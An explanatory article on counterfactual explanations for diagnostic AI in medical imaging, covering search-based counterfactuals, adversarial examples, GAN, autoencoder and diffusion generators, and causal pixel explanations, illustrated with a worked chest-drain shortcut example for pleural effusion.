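# Counterfactual explanations for diagnostic AI in medical imaging, and whether they help clinicians rely on it justifiably

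## What a counterfactual explanation says, and when reliance is justified

A counterfactual explanation of a diagnostic program's output is a version of the original image, such as a chest X-ray, brain scan or photograph of a skin lesion, altered so that the program gives a different answer. If a program labels an X-ray "pneumonia", the counterfactual explanation is a second X-ray, as similar to the first as possible, that the program labels "no pneumonia". Comparing the two shows something the label depended on. Researchers have proposed such images as an aid for clinicians who use diagnostic software and for the engineers and auditors who check it. It is harder to establish whether the images help clinicians follow right diagnoses and reject wrong ones than whether clinicians like them.

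The programs are classifiers, which are functions fitted to a large set of labelled images that take the pixel values of a new image and return a predicted class or a probability. A classifier typically computes a score *s*, which can be any real number, and converts it to a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. If the software reports disease above 0.5, the images with a score of 0 make up the decision boundary, where the prediction switches. A clinician can tell from a probability of 0.67 which side of the boundary an image is on, and roughly how far from it, but not which features of the image put it there.

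The omission matters because an accurate classifier can depend on the wrong features. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, lists classifiers for pneumonia and COVID-19 that relied on traces of portable X-ray machines and of particular hospitals. It also lists classifiers for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) that relied on the chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat it. Such a feature is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. The classifier looks accurate while the shortcut is present, but its accuracy drops when the shortcut is absent, as in an untreated patient who has no drain yet.

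The explanation that radiology software most often provides is a saliency map, a heat map of the image regions that contributed most to the prediction. Grad-CAM, a common way to compute one, follows the gradients of the predicted class back to the last network layer that still keeps track of position, producing a coarse overlay. The overlay shows where the influential region is but not what about that region mattered. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a map highlights an area in which a doctor recognises a kidney, nobody knows whether the kidney's shape or something else in the same place drove the output. Similarly, a highlight at the base of a lung could reflect fluid or a tube that happens to cross it. Saliency maps also located abnormalities less well than radiologists did in a comparison on chest X-rays described in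 Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*.

### The nearest input with a different prediction

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, gave the counterfactual explanation the form that most later work starts from. They had automated decisions about people in mind. A bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. Stated generally, the classifier returned one output because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned another had those values differed and everything else stayed the same. The ideal explanation changes the values as little as possible. Finding it is a minimisation:

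arg min over x′, max over λ, of  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ the candidate counterfactual, f(x′) the classifier's output for it, y′ the desired output, and d a measure of distance. The first term penalises a candidate for missing the desired output, and the second penalises it for differing from the original. The number λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second. In practice one solves for x′, raises λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. An optimiser that can train a classifier by adjusting its weights can generally also run this search, which keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead.

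The counterfactual that the search returns depends heavily on the distance measure, d. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (its typical spread across the data), because this tends to leave most features unchanged. Squared straight-line distance spreads small changes over all of them. When they used squared distance on a classifier that predicted law students' grades, with race coded as 0 or 1, the search returned race values of 0.3, 0.9 and −0.4. They fixed this by running the search twice, with race held at 0 and then at 1, and keeping the closer result.

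The same things happen in a small diagnostic example. Suppose a classifier detects pleural effusion, fluid between the lung and the chest wall, from two features of an X-ray: the opacity of the lung base (how pale it is, from 0 to 1) and whether a chest drain is present (1) or not (0).

score = 4 × opacity + 3 × drain − 3.5

A patient with an opacity of 0.3 and a drain gets a score of 1.2 + 3 − 3.5 = 0.7, a probability of 0.67, and the software reports an effusion. Either of two changes would reverse this prediction. Lowering the opacity below 0.125, where the score is 0, makes the prediction negative. Removing the drain lowers the score to −2.3 and the probability to 0.09. Both counterfactuals are true of the classifier, but the first sounds like ordinary radiology, since less fluid means no diagnosis. Only the second exposes the shortcut, because the diagnosis disappears while the lung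 looks the same. The presence of a drain lowers the opacity threshold for a positive prediction from 0.875 to 0.125.

An unconstrained search finds neither counterfactual. The nearest point on the boundary, in straight-line distance, has an opacity of 0.188 and a drain value of 0.916, which corresponds to no X-ray because a drain is either present or absent. Restricting the drain value to 0 or 1 fixes this but exposes a worse problem. The nearest counterfactual is then the change in opacity, at a distance of 0.175, whereas removing the drain is a move of 1, so the definition selects the explanation that hides the shortcut. Weighting by median absolute deviation doesn't help without a modification, because a drain that appears in fewer than half of the images has a median absolute deviation of zero, and the formula divides by it. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different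 counterfactuals in many situations, and they warn that a counterfactual that leaves a person's race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. Likewise, one that leaves the drain unchanged is no evidence that the drain was irrelevant.

### Adversarial examples and plausibility

Real classifiers take pixels as input and have no ready-made "drain" feature. Minimising the formula over pixels usually produces an image that looks identical to the original but gets a different label. Computer scientists call this an adversarial example and have studied it mainly as a security problem. Wachter and colleagues call the smallest alteration that changes an image's label "a counterfactual by a different name".

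A change too small to see can be enough to bring an image to the decision boundary. Suppose that the score is a weighted sum of a million pixels, each with a weight of 0.001 or −0.001. If every pixel shifts by 0.0007, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.0007 = 0.7. That is as much as the patient above needed, and no radiologist would notice the change. Real networks are not simple sums, and the cause of adversarial examples is in dispute. One explanation, given by Freiesleben (2020) in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, is that training images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and those of different classes lie far apart. The closest input with another label is therefore probably unlike the training images, and the classifier's output is unreliable for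 such inputs. He also reports a rival view, due to Ilyas and colleagues, that the invisible patterns are useful predictors that people do not use. If that is right, an adversarial example can accurately show what the classifier depends on, even if a human reader can learn nothing from it.

Restricting the search to a few pixels does not solve the problem. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* reports that altering a single pixel produced adversarial images in nearly every type of medical dataset tested.

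Researchers disagree about what separates a counterfactual explanation from an adversarial attack. Wachter and colleagues require the altered image in an explanation to come from a possible world as well as be close to the original. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reply that adversarial images are possible enough, since they still work after someone prints and photographs them. They argue that an explanation differs because it changes something people understand, such as an applicant's income, rather than a pattern of pixels that nobody understands. Freiesleben instead proposes a formal criterion, that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual need not be. A classifier that never erred would therefore have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, such as the 9 that most resembles a given 3.

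His criterion is clear, but it does not pick out the useful images in the effusion example. If the drain is deleted from the X-ray of a patient who does have fluid, the classifier wrongly classifies the image as showing no effusion. The most informative counterfactual in the example is therefore a misclassified one. It is informative because a clinician can see and name what has changed, and on this point Browne and Swift have the stronger argument.

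In practice, researchers add a constraint to the formula that x′ must be a plausible image, one that could be a scan or photograph of a real patient. *CF-OPT* (2024) states this constraint but notes that the literature has no agreed definition of plausibility, because the true distribution of the data is unknown and has to be approximated. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, doubt that an auditor needs the constraint. They argue that an audit should reveal when a small alteration with no medical meaning turns "healthy" into "diseased". This seems right for an engineer deciding whether the software is fit for use. But for a clinician diagnosing one patient, an invisible change shows only that the classifier is fragile, not what it responded to in that patient's X-ray.

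### Claims about the classifier and claims about the patient

Wachter and colleagues base their definition on a form of statement from the theory of knowledge: if q were false, S would not believe p. Such a statement describes what S believes, and S may be mistaken. In one of their examples, a person thinks a man is trustworthy because he is a Capricorn. It is useful to know that she would not trust him if he had been born in June, although birthdays have no bearing on honesty. Similarly, the statement "Without the drain, the classifier would not report an effusion" can be true of the classifier without showing that the patient has an effusion.

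The clinician would like to know whether the classifier would still report an effusion if this patient had none. This is close to a condition that philosophers call sensitivity (the medical term means something else), which a belief meets if the person would not hold it were it false. A counterfactual explanation does not establish that the classifier's report meets this condition.

A claim about the patient also needs a different image, one showing what this X-ray would have looked like had the patient never had an effusion. The pale area would be gone, and so would the drain, because nobody would have put one in. With both features at 0, the score is −3.5 and the probability 0.03. This image is a better picture of the patient in good health but a worse test of the classifier, because two features changed together and the reader cannot tell which of them affected the score. Computing it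 properly requires a structural causal model, a set of equations stating how each variable arises from its causes. An altered X-ray does not itself show whether it is meant to describe the patient or test the classifier, so whoever displays it has to say which.

The distinction hardly arises for the loan applicant. Browne and Swift observe that in lending or bail the algorithm's output determines the outcome, with no independent fact to compare it to, whereas an ordinary prediction is a claim about the world that observation can check. A diagnosis can be checked in this way. "Earn £45,000" is therefore usable advice, but following "remove the drain" would lower the classifier's probability from 0.67 to 0.09 without treating the fluid. Few doctors would mistake that for a treatment, but subtler versions of the mistake are easier to make. *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of explanations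 in clinical decision support, warns that clinicians may take an association in the software's explanation for a cause.

### Two grounds for relying on a prediction

Reliance is justified when a clinician follows a prediction with good reason to think it right, or rejects it with good reason to think it wrong. A clinician can rely justifiably and still be mistaken, for example by acting on a laboratory test that is nearly always correct but is wrong this time. Following wrong predictions is over-reliance, and rejecting right ones is under-reliance. Justified reliance differs from trust, because an explanation that made clinicians trust every prediction more would lead them to accept more wrong predictions as well as more right ones. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial of September 2026, therefore calls for studies that record users'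 opinions and whether they accept and reject advice appropriately.

Good reasons to rely on a classifier come from its known accuracy on similar patients, which is how doctors come to rely on most tests, or from evidence about the case at hand. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* compares the two using the example of a blood test. Doctors know which chemical reactions make the test work in general, but nothing explains an individual result. A classifier can come with an explanation of its individual predictions, which a doctor can inspect for patterns that suggest a prediction is false.

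In 2021, Ghassemi and colleagues disputed that explanations can supply this second kind of reason. Cinà and colleagues summarise their view as being that explanation methods can be useful for studying a classifier in general but fail for the individual patient, because users too often cannot tell whether an explanation is sensible and fall back on unwarranted intuition. Other critics conclude that hospitals should judge diagnostic software by trials, as they judge drugs, and treat explanation as secondary. *“Just” accuracy?* summarises the philosopher Alex John London's argument that many medical treatments work for reasons nobody fully understands, and that demonstrated accuracy is what counts.

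Cinà and colleagues reply that the first objection is weaker for health records, where each input has a plain meaning and a doctor can judge whether glucose and body mass index were sensible things to single out. They grant that images are different, because a pixel means nothing by itself, so the objection remains largely unanswered for medical imaging. A counterfactual image partly addresses it by showing the change in a form that radiologists are trained to read. But their judgment of whether the change makes sense is still an intuition, and someone has to test whether it is reliable.

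Their argument about trials is stronger. A classifier can be both validated and explained. Trials are slow and expensive, they often enrol unrepresentative patients, and their results go out of date. An explanation can make a trial unnecessary by revealing that a classifier is clinically absurd. Ghassemi and colleagues could accept all of this, since it concerns the classifier in general.

The better argument for explaining single cases starts from the word "similar" in the first ground. Suppose trials show that nine in ten of the effusion classifier's positive predictions are correct. That figure is an average over patients whose fluid is plainly visible and patients flagged mostly because of a drain, and it may be far too high for the second group. A counterfactual can show the clinician which group a patient belongs to, which the average cannot. On this view, using counterfactuals requires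 more validation, because someone has to measure the classifier's accuracy in each group.

### When a counterfactual can reveal a wrong prediction

Consider four patients for whom the effusion classifier gives a positive prediction.

| Patient | Opacity | Drain | Probability | What the opacity is | Prediction | Change that undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | no | 0.57 | fluid | right | opacity below 0.875 |
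| B | 0.95 | no | 0.57 | pneumonia | wrong | opacity below 0.875 |
| C | 0.30 | yes | 0.67 | fluid | right | drain removed |
| D | 0.30 | yes | 0.67 | scarring, fluid already drained | wrong | drain removed |

Patients A and B get the same counterfactual, and so do C and D, because the altered image is computed only from the original image and the classifier. It therefore cannot contain any fact about the patient that was in neither. The counterfactual distinguishes predictions that depend on a real sign from those that depend on a shortcut. This only partly matches the distinction the clinician wants to make, between correct and incorrect predictions.

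For patient D, the counterfactual works as its advocates hope. When the drain is removed from the image, the software no longer diagnoses an effusion, so the clinician has good reason to disregard the software and read the X-ray unaided. The same is true for patient C, even though that prediction was correct. Discovering the shortcut removes the support for a prediction but doesn't show that the prediction is false. A clinician who concluded "no effusion" from it would send patient C home with fluid in the chest.

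In patient B, the classifier has misread a real opacity of the kind an effusion produces. The counterfactual shows a clearer lung base and a negative result, which is what a sound classifier would produce for patient A. A radiologist may still catch the error from the shape of the shadow or the patient's fever. But that knowledge comes from outside the explanation, and a convincing picture may make the radiologist less inclined to look for it. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

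How much a clinician gains overall depends on how strongly shortcuts are associated with errors. Suppose that of 100 positive predictions, 70 depend on opacity, of which 63 are right, and 30 depend on the drain, of which 15 are right. A clinician who sets aside the drain-based predictions and reads those X-rays afresh gets a second chance at 15 of the 22 errors. But the clinician also sets aside 15 correct predictions, and the other 7 errors come with a persuasive image. Now suppose that 27 of the 30 drain-based predictions were right, the same rate as the others. The counterfactual would expose the shortcut just as clearly, but knowing about the shortcut would not help the clinician tell which predictions were wrong.

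All of this assumes that, for patients C and D, the software shows the X-ray without the drain. But the nearest realistic counterfactual for both lowers the opacity from 0.3 to 0.125. If the software displayed only that image, all four patients would look like A.

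## Generating counterfactual images with a trained image generator

In the effusion example, deleting the chest drain meant changing one number from 1 to 0. In a real X-ray, the drain is a pale line across ribs and lung, so deleting it means drawing whatever lies behind it. A search over pixels rarely does this because it usually finds an invisible adversarial change first. Most methods therefore add a generator, a second trained model that produces realistic altered images, and consider only changes the generator can draw.

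Kelly and colleagues object that using a generator explains one black box with another, so a change in the image may reflect either the classifier or what was common in the generator's training images. For example, a generator trained mostly on X-rays without drains may leave drains out, whatever the classifier responds to. The designs below differ mainly in how they connect the generator to the classifier, which largely determines what a reader can infer from the image.

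### Translating between healthy and diseased images

Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, explained a classifier that separates normal chest X-rays from those with lung opacity, which they treat as pneumonia. The ideal training data for the generator would be pairs of X-rays of the same patient that differ only in whether pneumonia is present, but such pairs hardly exist, so they used a CycleGAN, which can learn from two unpaired collections, here normal images X and pneumonia images Y. One generator, G, turns normal images into pneumonia images, and another, F, does the reverse. Each generator has a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability that an image is a real member of the target collection. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are named for the contest between these networks, in which training alternately improves the discriminators at detecting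 generated images and the generators at producing images that pass as real.

Four quantities, or losses, steer the training:

L_GAN(G, D_Y) = E_y[log D_Y(y)] + E_x[log(1 − D_Y(G(x)))]

L_cycle = E_x[‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁] + E_y[‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁]

L_identity = E_y[‖G(y) − y‖₁] + E_x[‖F(x) − x‖₁]

L_counter = E_x[‖C(G(x)) − (0, 1)‖²] + E_y[‖C(F(y)) − (1, 0)‖²]

E_x is the average over normal images and E_y the average over pneumonia images, ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute pixel differences, and D_Y is the discriminator for pneumonia images. C is the classifier, which returns the probability of "normal" followed by that of "pneumonia". The generators minimise L_GAN(G, D_Y) + L_GAN(F, D_X) + 10 L_cycle + L_identity + L_counter, and the discriminators maximise it.

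The adversarial loss, L_GAN, makes the output realistic. The cycle loss penalizes differences between an original image and the result of translating it to the other collection and back, which makes G less likely to produce an image of a different patient with pneumonia. The identity loss penalizes changes to an image that already belongs to the target collection. Only L_counter involves the classifier, and it is large when the classifier does not give a translated image the opposite prediction.

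Adding L_counter to the CycleGAN raised the flip rate, the share of counterfactual images that change the classifier's prediction, from 37.75% to 94.68% on 2,972 test images. Without L_counter, the CycleGAN still moved images towards the other collection, but the prediction usually stayed the same, presumably because the classifier responds to only some of the differences between normal and diseased lungs. A convincing picture of pneumonia clearing up is therefore weak evidence about a classifier that was not used to produce it.

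The flip rate also depended on the direction of the change. It was 99.77% for images labelled normal (4 failures in 1,770) but 87.19% for images labelled lung opacity (154 failures in 1,202). Removing disease therefore failed about one time in eight, and clinicians need this kind of change when the software reports disease. One possible reason for the difference is that adding a single opaque patch can make a clear lung look diseased, whereas the classifier may keep predicting disease until every suspicious feature is removed. Software can catch these failures by running the classifier on the altered image before displaying it, but the clinician then gets no explanation for those patients.

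The overall flip rate hides a problem with false positives. The formulas sort the training images by their true labels, so L_counter trains F, the generator that removes pneumonia, only on X-rays that show pneumonia. F also has to explain the classifier's mistaken reports of pneumonia in healthy patients, but L_identity trains it to return healthy X-rays unchanged. The formulas therefore make a useful image less likely in the cases where the clinician most needs one. Sorting the training images by the classifier's predictions would remove this conflict.

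The targets (0, 1) and (1, 0) are also a choice. Suppose G turns a normal image into one with probabilities (0.3, 0.7). The prediction has already flipped, but the image still adds 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 to L_counter, so training pushes G to add more opacity. With a target of (0.49, 0.51), which Mertes and colleagues mention as an alternative, the same image would add 0.07, and training would pull it back towards the decision boundary. They chose the extreme targets because they wanted images that people without medical training could read, and they tested the images on such people.

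For the effusion classifier, the target probability determines whether the generator has to remove the drain. With a target just below 0.5, it only needs to make patient C's lung base slightly clearer, and the drain can stay. A generator trained towards 0 also has to remove the drain, because even a completely clear lung base leaves the probability at 0.38 while the drain is present. The exaggerated image therefore shows that the classifier uses the drain as a shortcut, but it also clears the opacity, so it doesn't separate the two effects.

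G and F also return only one picture per patient, although many pictures would flip the prediction. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026), a paper on GAN counterfactuals for medical images, describes the task as a one-to-many mapping in which specific counterfactuals have to come from random draws. For patient C, one draw might clear the fluid and another might remove the drain, and a clinician who sees only one of them would not know that the other exists.

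### Moving a compressed code

A new classifier requires a newly trained G and F. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, wanted a generator that works with any existing classifier, so they trained one with no classifier involved. Their generator is an autoencoder, a network in two halves. The encoder E compresses an X-ray x into a list of numbers, the code z, and the decoder D rebuilds the X-ray from it. Training requires only X-rays, without labels, and the two halves improve as the rebuilt images come closer to the originals. Explaining a prediction f(x) then takes two formulas:

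z_λ = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z

x′_λ = D(z_λ)

The derivative is the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the code, the direction in which a small change to the code raises the prediction fastest. A positive λ moves the code in that direction, and a negative λ moves it in the opposite direction. Decoding the codes for a range of λ produces a series of images. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a study with two radiologists, showed these images as a short looping video in which the relevant features disappear.

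An adversarial attack also follows a gradient, but it changes the pixels directly. Here the gradient passes through the decoder, so each step must produce an image the decoder can generate. Cohen and colleagues call this "the exact opposite of an adversarial attack". A decoder fitted to X-rays cannot easily produce the invisible, pixel-by-pixel changes that such an attack makes.

How well this works depends on the size of the code. With a large code, the changes were spotty and did not clearly alter the disease. With a smaller one, changing the code made an enlarged heart grow or shrink as a whole. If the code was too small, details such as the ribs vanished. Cohen and colleagues chose 4,608 numbers after judging the results by eye. Larger codes scored better on overlap between the changed area and an expert's outline of the disease, but their images were less useful as explanations, so someone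 tuning an autoencoder by that score would have picked a worse one.

A simple search sets the size of the step by finding the values of λ at which the prediction has fallen by 30% and risen by 5%, which mark the ends of the video. A 30% fall does not always flip the prediction. An X-ray with a probability of 0.9 would still be at about 0.6 in the last frame, so a counterfactual in the strict sense requires continuing until the probability crosses 0.5.

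A prediction can also flip without any shift. When Cohen and colleagues only encoded and decoded images, predictions fell by an average of 0.12 for images with disease and 0.04 for those without. One classifier's average probability for X-rays with an effusion dropped from 0.54 to 0.32, crossing the usual threshold while λ was still 0. A fair comparison is therefore between the final frame and the rebuilt image at λ = 0, as in their heat maps. Comparing the final frame with the original would also count the fall in probability caused by rebuilding the image.

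This could hide a shortcut entirely, because a code that omits the ribs might well omit a chest drain too. Patient C's prediction would then flip in the rebuilt image, and no value of λ could show the drain fading because it would already be gone. A large drop in the prediction score at λ = 0 is a warning that the classifier uses something the autoencoder cannot reproduce.

If the code keeps the drain, Latent Shift changes it along with the opacity. The gradient of the effusion score is 4 for opacity and 3 for the drain, so in an ideal code with one number for each feature, the two change in that ratio. Patient C therefore reaches the boundary at the impossible point that the unconstrained search found earlier, with a fraction of a drain. The image would show a slightly fainter drain above a slightly clearer lung. Continuing the video makes both changes easier to see, which is one reason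 to prefer an animation to a single frame.

Separating the features requires a different search. In *CheXplaining in Style*, Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022) manipulate specific directions in the code of a StyleGAN, a type of GAN, and add a procedure called EigenFind to reduce computing time. If one direction controls the drain and another the fluid, a reader can see each effect separately, but this separation is not guaranteed.

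*Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* instead treats the edit as a search, as Wachter and colleagues do, but gives separate weights to reaching the desired prediction and staying close to the original image. Keeping the first weight fixed while gradually lowering the second produces a progression from normal to abnormal. The classifier was trained for this purpose, alongside a model that estimates an interval around its predictions, so the method is harder to add to software already in use.

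### A series of images at chosen probabilities

Unlike a Latent Shift video, where the probability in each frame depends on the step, the generator in *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly* (Singla, Eslami and colleagues, 2021) takes the desired probability as an input. Given an X-ray x and a probability c, it returns an image for which the classifier's output should be close to c. Setting c to 0.1, 0.2 and so on gives a series of images that crosses the decision boundary in even steps, so a reader can see which change goes with which rise in probability.

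Training divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and takes 2,500 to 3,000 images for each, sorted by the classifier's own output. A false positive therefore gets the same treatment as a true positive, which avoids the conflict in the GANterfactual formulas. The generator, G(E(x), c), minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

λ₁ · L_cGAN + λ₂ · L_f + λ₃ · L_rec

The first loss is an adversarial loss that encourages realistic images. The second includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the classifier's output for the new image and the requested output c. The third requires the generator to return the original image when c equals the original prediction, and to recover the original after changing it to match some other c and then changing it back.

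The flip rates were 91% for an enlarged heart, 97% for pleural effusion and 98% for fluid in the lung tissue. The test was strict, since the probability had to move by more than 0.8 to count as a flip. However, Singla and colleagues calculated them only on images that the classifier had placed below 0.2 or above 0.8, so the rates provide little evidence about borderline patients.

GANs with an encoder tend to lose small or unusual details, including implanted devices. If a pacemaker vanishes from the altered image, a radiologist may suspect that it shows a different patient. Singla and colleagues therefore added a segmentation network and an object detector to L_rec. The network outlines the heart and lungs, and the loss averages the error within each region, so that the rest of the image doesn't outweigh errors in a small region. The loss also rises if the detector finds a device in the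 original but not in the reconstruction. With both additions, the detector found the pacemaker in 52% of counterfactual images, up from 40% with a plain pixel loss. For other hardware, the figure rose from 32% to 63%. The detector was only 80% accurate, so these numbers are rough, but around half of the pacemakers seem to have disappeared.

L_rec can hinder the search for shortcuts because it also discourages the generator from removing a chest drain. The generator can still remove it, since the loss applies to the reconstructions and not to the counterfactual itself. But it must then restore the drain from an image that no longer shows it, which is harder than keeping the drain throughout. When a device does disappear, the reader can't tell whether the classifier depended on it or the generator failed to draw it. Generating an image at the classifier's original probability helps to distinguish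 the two. If the device is missing from that image too, the generator is at fault.

To prepare for this, Singla and colleagues trained the segmentation network on 385 outlined X-rays, drew boxes by hand on 300 images for each kind of object, and trained a separate generator for every diagnosis. Their method also needs the classifier's gradients, even though their title refers to the classifier as a "black box".

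### Adding and removing noise

Newer methods mostly replace the GAN with a diffusion model, which is easier to train and reproduces fine texture better. A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. Fang, Wu and colleagues, in *DiffExplainer*, who work with CT scans of the lungs, write the noisy version of an image x₀ at step t as

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

where ε is random noise and α_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. At α_t = 0.5 the image and the noise have equal weights, about 0.71 each. A network learns to estimate the noise in x_t. Writing ε̂ for the estimate, one step of removal is

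x_(t−1) = √α_(t−1) · (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂)/√α_t + √(1 − α_(t−1)) · ε̂

The fraction is an estimate of the clean image. The formula adds slightly less noise to this estimate than the current image contains. Repeating the step down to t = 0 produces a clean image.

One way to turn this into a counterfactual is to add some noise to the patient's scan and let the classifier steer its removal. At each step the estimate ε̂ is replaced by

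ε̂ − s · √(1 − α_t) · ∇ log p(y′ | x_t)

where p(y′ | x_t) is the probability that the classifier gives to the desired answer y′, ∇ is its gradient with respect to the noisy image, and s sets how strongly the classifier steers. The amount of noise limits the size of the change. With a little noise the anatomy survives but a large effusion may survive too, and with a lot of noise the result may show somebody else's chest. The classifier also needs care, because a network trained on clean scans gives unreliable gradients on noisy ones. A common remedy is to apply it to the guess at the clean image. Too high a value of s can bring back adversarial patterns, since the gradient then outweighs the diffusion model's sense of what a scan looks like.

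The other way is to edit a code, as in Latent Shift, with a diffusion model as the decoder. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, do this for microscope slides of tumours, with a system called MoPaDi. Software cuts each slide into tiles. An encoder summarises a tile in 512 numbers, z, and the diffusion model uses z to guide the removal of noise. Running the removal backwards on the original tile gives a noise image x_T, which retains the detail that z leaves out. The edit changes only z:

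ẑ = z + α · 512 · d

x̂ = D(x_T, ẑ)

Here α is the strength of the edit (unrelated to α_t above), and d is the direction that raises the classifier's score for the target class. If the classifier is a weighted sum, d is its list of weights, and for a more complicated classifier, d is the gradient of the score. Keeping x_T fixed preserves most of the tissue's layout and ensures that the same tile and settings always produce the same result.

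At the higher strengths, the classifier's prediction flipped for nearly all tiles, including 98.8% for a classifier that distinguishes two types of lung cancer. Žigutytė and colleagues had raised α in preliminary runs until most tiles flipped, so the high rates are partly a result of the settings. The rates also apply only to single tiles. A patient's diagnosis draws on many tiles together, and MoPaDi edits the five most influential ones separately, so flipping one tile does not necessarily change the diagnosis. The synthetic tiles were convincing enough that three pathologists and a trainee took 41.7% of them for real in a blinded test.

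Some generated tiles whose classification had changed from squamous cell carcinoma to adenocarcinoma still showed squamous features. Žigutytė and colleagues suggest that the classifier may prioritize other features. That would be a useful finding about the classifier, but the objection of Kelly and colleagues applies in full here, because a generator that struggles to redraw squamous features could produce the same result.

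A more basic restriction of MoPaDi is that its classifiers take the code z as input, so it can explain only classifiers built on its own encoder, not one that a hospital has already bought. Fang and colleagues explain existing classifiers by training a small "agent" model to stand in for them. The agent converts the diffusion code into an approximation of the classifier's last-layer features, then applies the classifier's own final weights to them. The agent's gradient gives the direction of the edit, and the real classifier scores the resulting image. The same compute-intensive autoencoder can then serve many classifiers, with a new agent for each.

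They tried this on a classifier that predicts whether patients with fibrotic lung disease will die within a year. The agent's predictions matched the classifier's on 96% of test cases. In one undecided case, the classifier's raw score for death rose from 0.25 to 0.90 as the edit grew stronger, so the direction taken from the agent also worked on the classifier. When their predictions differ, the agent may give the wrong direction for the edit, and only the final check on the classifier itself would reveal the error.

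Fang and colleagues also report that two GAN-based autoencoders produced realistic CT images but could not reproduce the patient's own airways and vessels, so they did not use them for counterfactuals. For scans where disease appears as fine texture, this is the strongest reason to use diffusion despite the computing power it requires. Their diffusion autoencoder used eight V100 graphics processors, and MoPaDi's used four or eight of the newer A100s, with a separate model for each dataset.

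### Whole scans and written instructions

DiffExplainer takes only four slices from each CT scan. A radiologist scrolls through the whole volume, and a lesion removed from one slice may still be visible in the next. A generator that edits the whole volume at once avoids this problem, but a 256 × 256 × 256 volume contains 256 times as many values as one of its slices, and there are far fewer volumes than slices to train on.

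Diffusion models trained on scans and their written reports can edit images from text prompts, such as "no pleural effusion". The edited image reflects what the phrase usually means in the reports. Unless the classifier steers the edit or checks the result, the changes may not reflect what the classifier uses, as with a CycleGAN without L_counter. Prompts are more promising when the user already suspects that the classifier relies on a particular feature. An engineer could ask for patient C's X-ray without the drain and see whether the prediction changes. However, drains and fluid occur together in the training data, so the model may remove the fluid as well.

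The classifier may itself be a vision-language model that compares an image with phrases such as "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion" and returns a score for each. The gradient methods above can use that score in place of f(x), but changing the wording in effect changes the classifier and may give a different counterfactual. A model that writes a free-text report has no single score for these methods to use, so someone must first define what counts as a changed answer.

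### Choosing a design

| Design | What a new classifier requires | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual (Mertes and colleagues) | gradients during training, and two new generators | one fixed two-class classifier and many patients |
| Latent Shift (Cohen and colleagues) | gradients for each explanation, no new training | comparing several existing X-ray classifiers |
| Progressive series (Singla and colleagues) | gradients, a new generator per diagnosis, outlines and boxes drawn by hand | showing what changes at each level of probability |
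| MoPaDi (Žigutytė and colleagues) | a classifier built on MoPaDi's encoder | research on tissue slides |
| DiffExplainer (Fang and colleagues) | last-layer features and weights, and a small agent | existing classifiers of finely textured scans |

For a team with an existing chest X-ray classifier, Latent Shift is the sensible place to start, because a trained autoencoder is publicly available and the check at λ = 0 quickly shows whether it can reproduce the features the classifier uses. If it cannot, a diffusion autoencoder with an agent is the better choice. A hospital that buys software returning only a probability cannot use any of the five methods as they stand, because each requires gradients or internal features that the vendor would have to provide.

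## Generating counterfactuals from causal evidence and causal models

A hospital whose software returns only a prediction can still investigate that prediction by covering or altering parts of the image and checking whether it changes. Kelly and colleagues construct counterfactual images this way, and call their evidence causal because they treat the pixels as causes of the classifier's output. Other researchers use "causal" for methods that model the causes of the image, such as the patient's age, sex and disease. For patient C, covering the drain tests whether it causes the prediction. Modelling the causes of the image instead addresses what the X-ray would have shown without the effusion, in which case the drain would be absent along with the fluid.

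### Pixels as causes of the prediction

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, give every pixel a switch. At 1 the pixel keeps its value, and at 0 a fixed masking value, often black, replaces it. The outcome is whether the classifier still gives the partly masked image its original label. A sufficient explanation is a set of pixels, E, that meets two conditions:

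1. With every pixel outside E masked, the classifier gives the original label.
2. No smaller set within E does the same.

An image can have several such sets. Chockler and colleagues found four in one photograph of a starfish. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) defines a complete explanation as a set that is both sufficient and necessary, with no redundant pixels. A set is necessary if masking it changes the label while the rest of the image stays visible. In a patient with fluid at the base of both lungs, either base might be sufficient for the label "effusion". A complete explanation would then have to include both, because masking only one would leave the other visible and the label unchanged.

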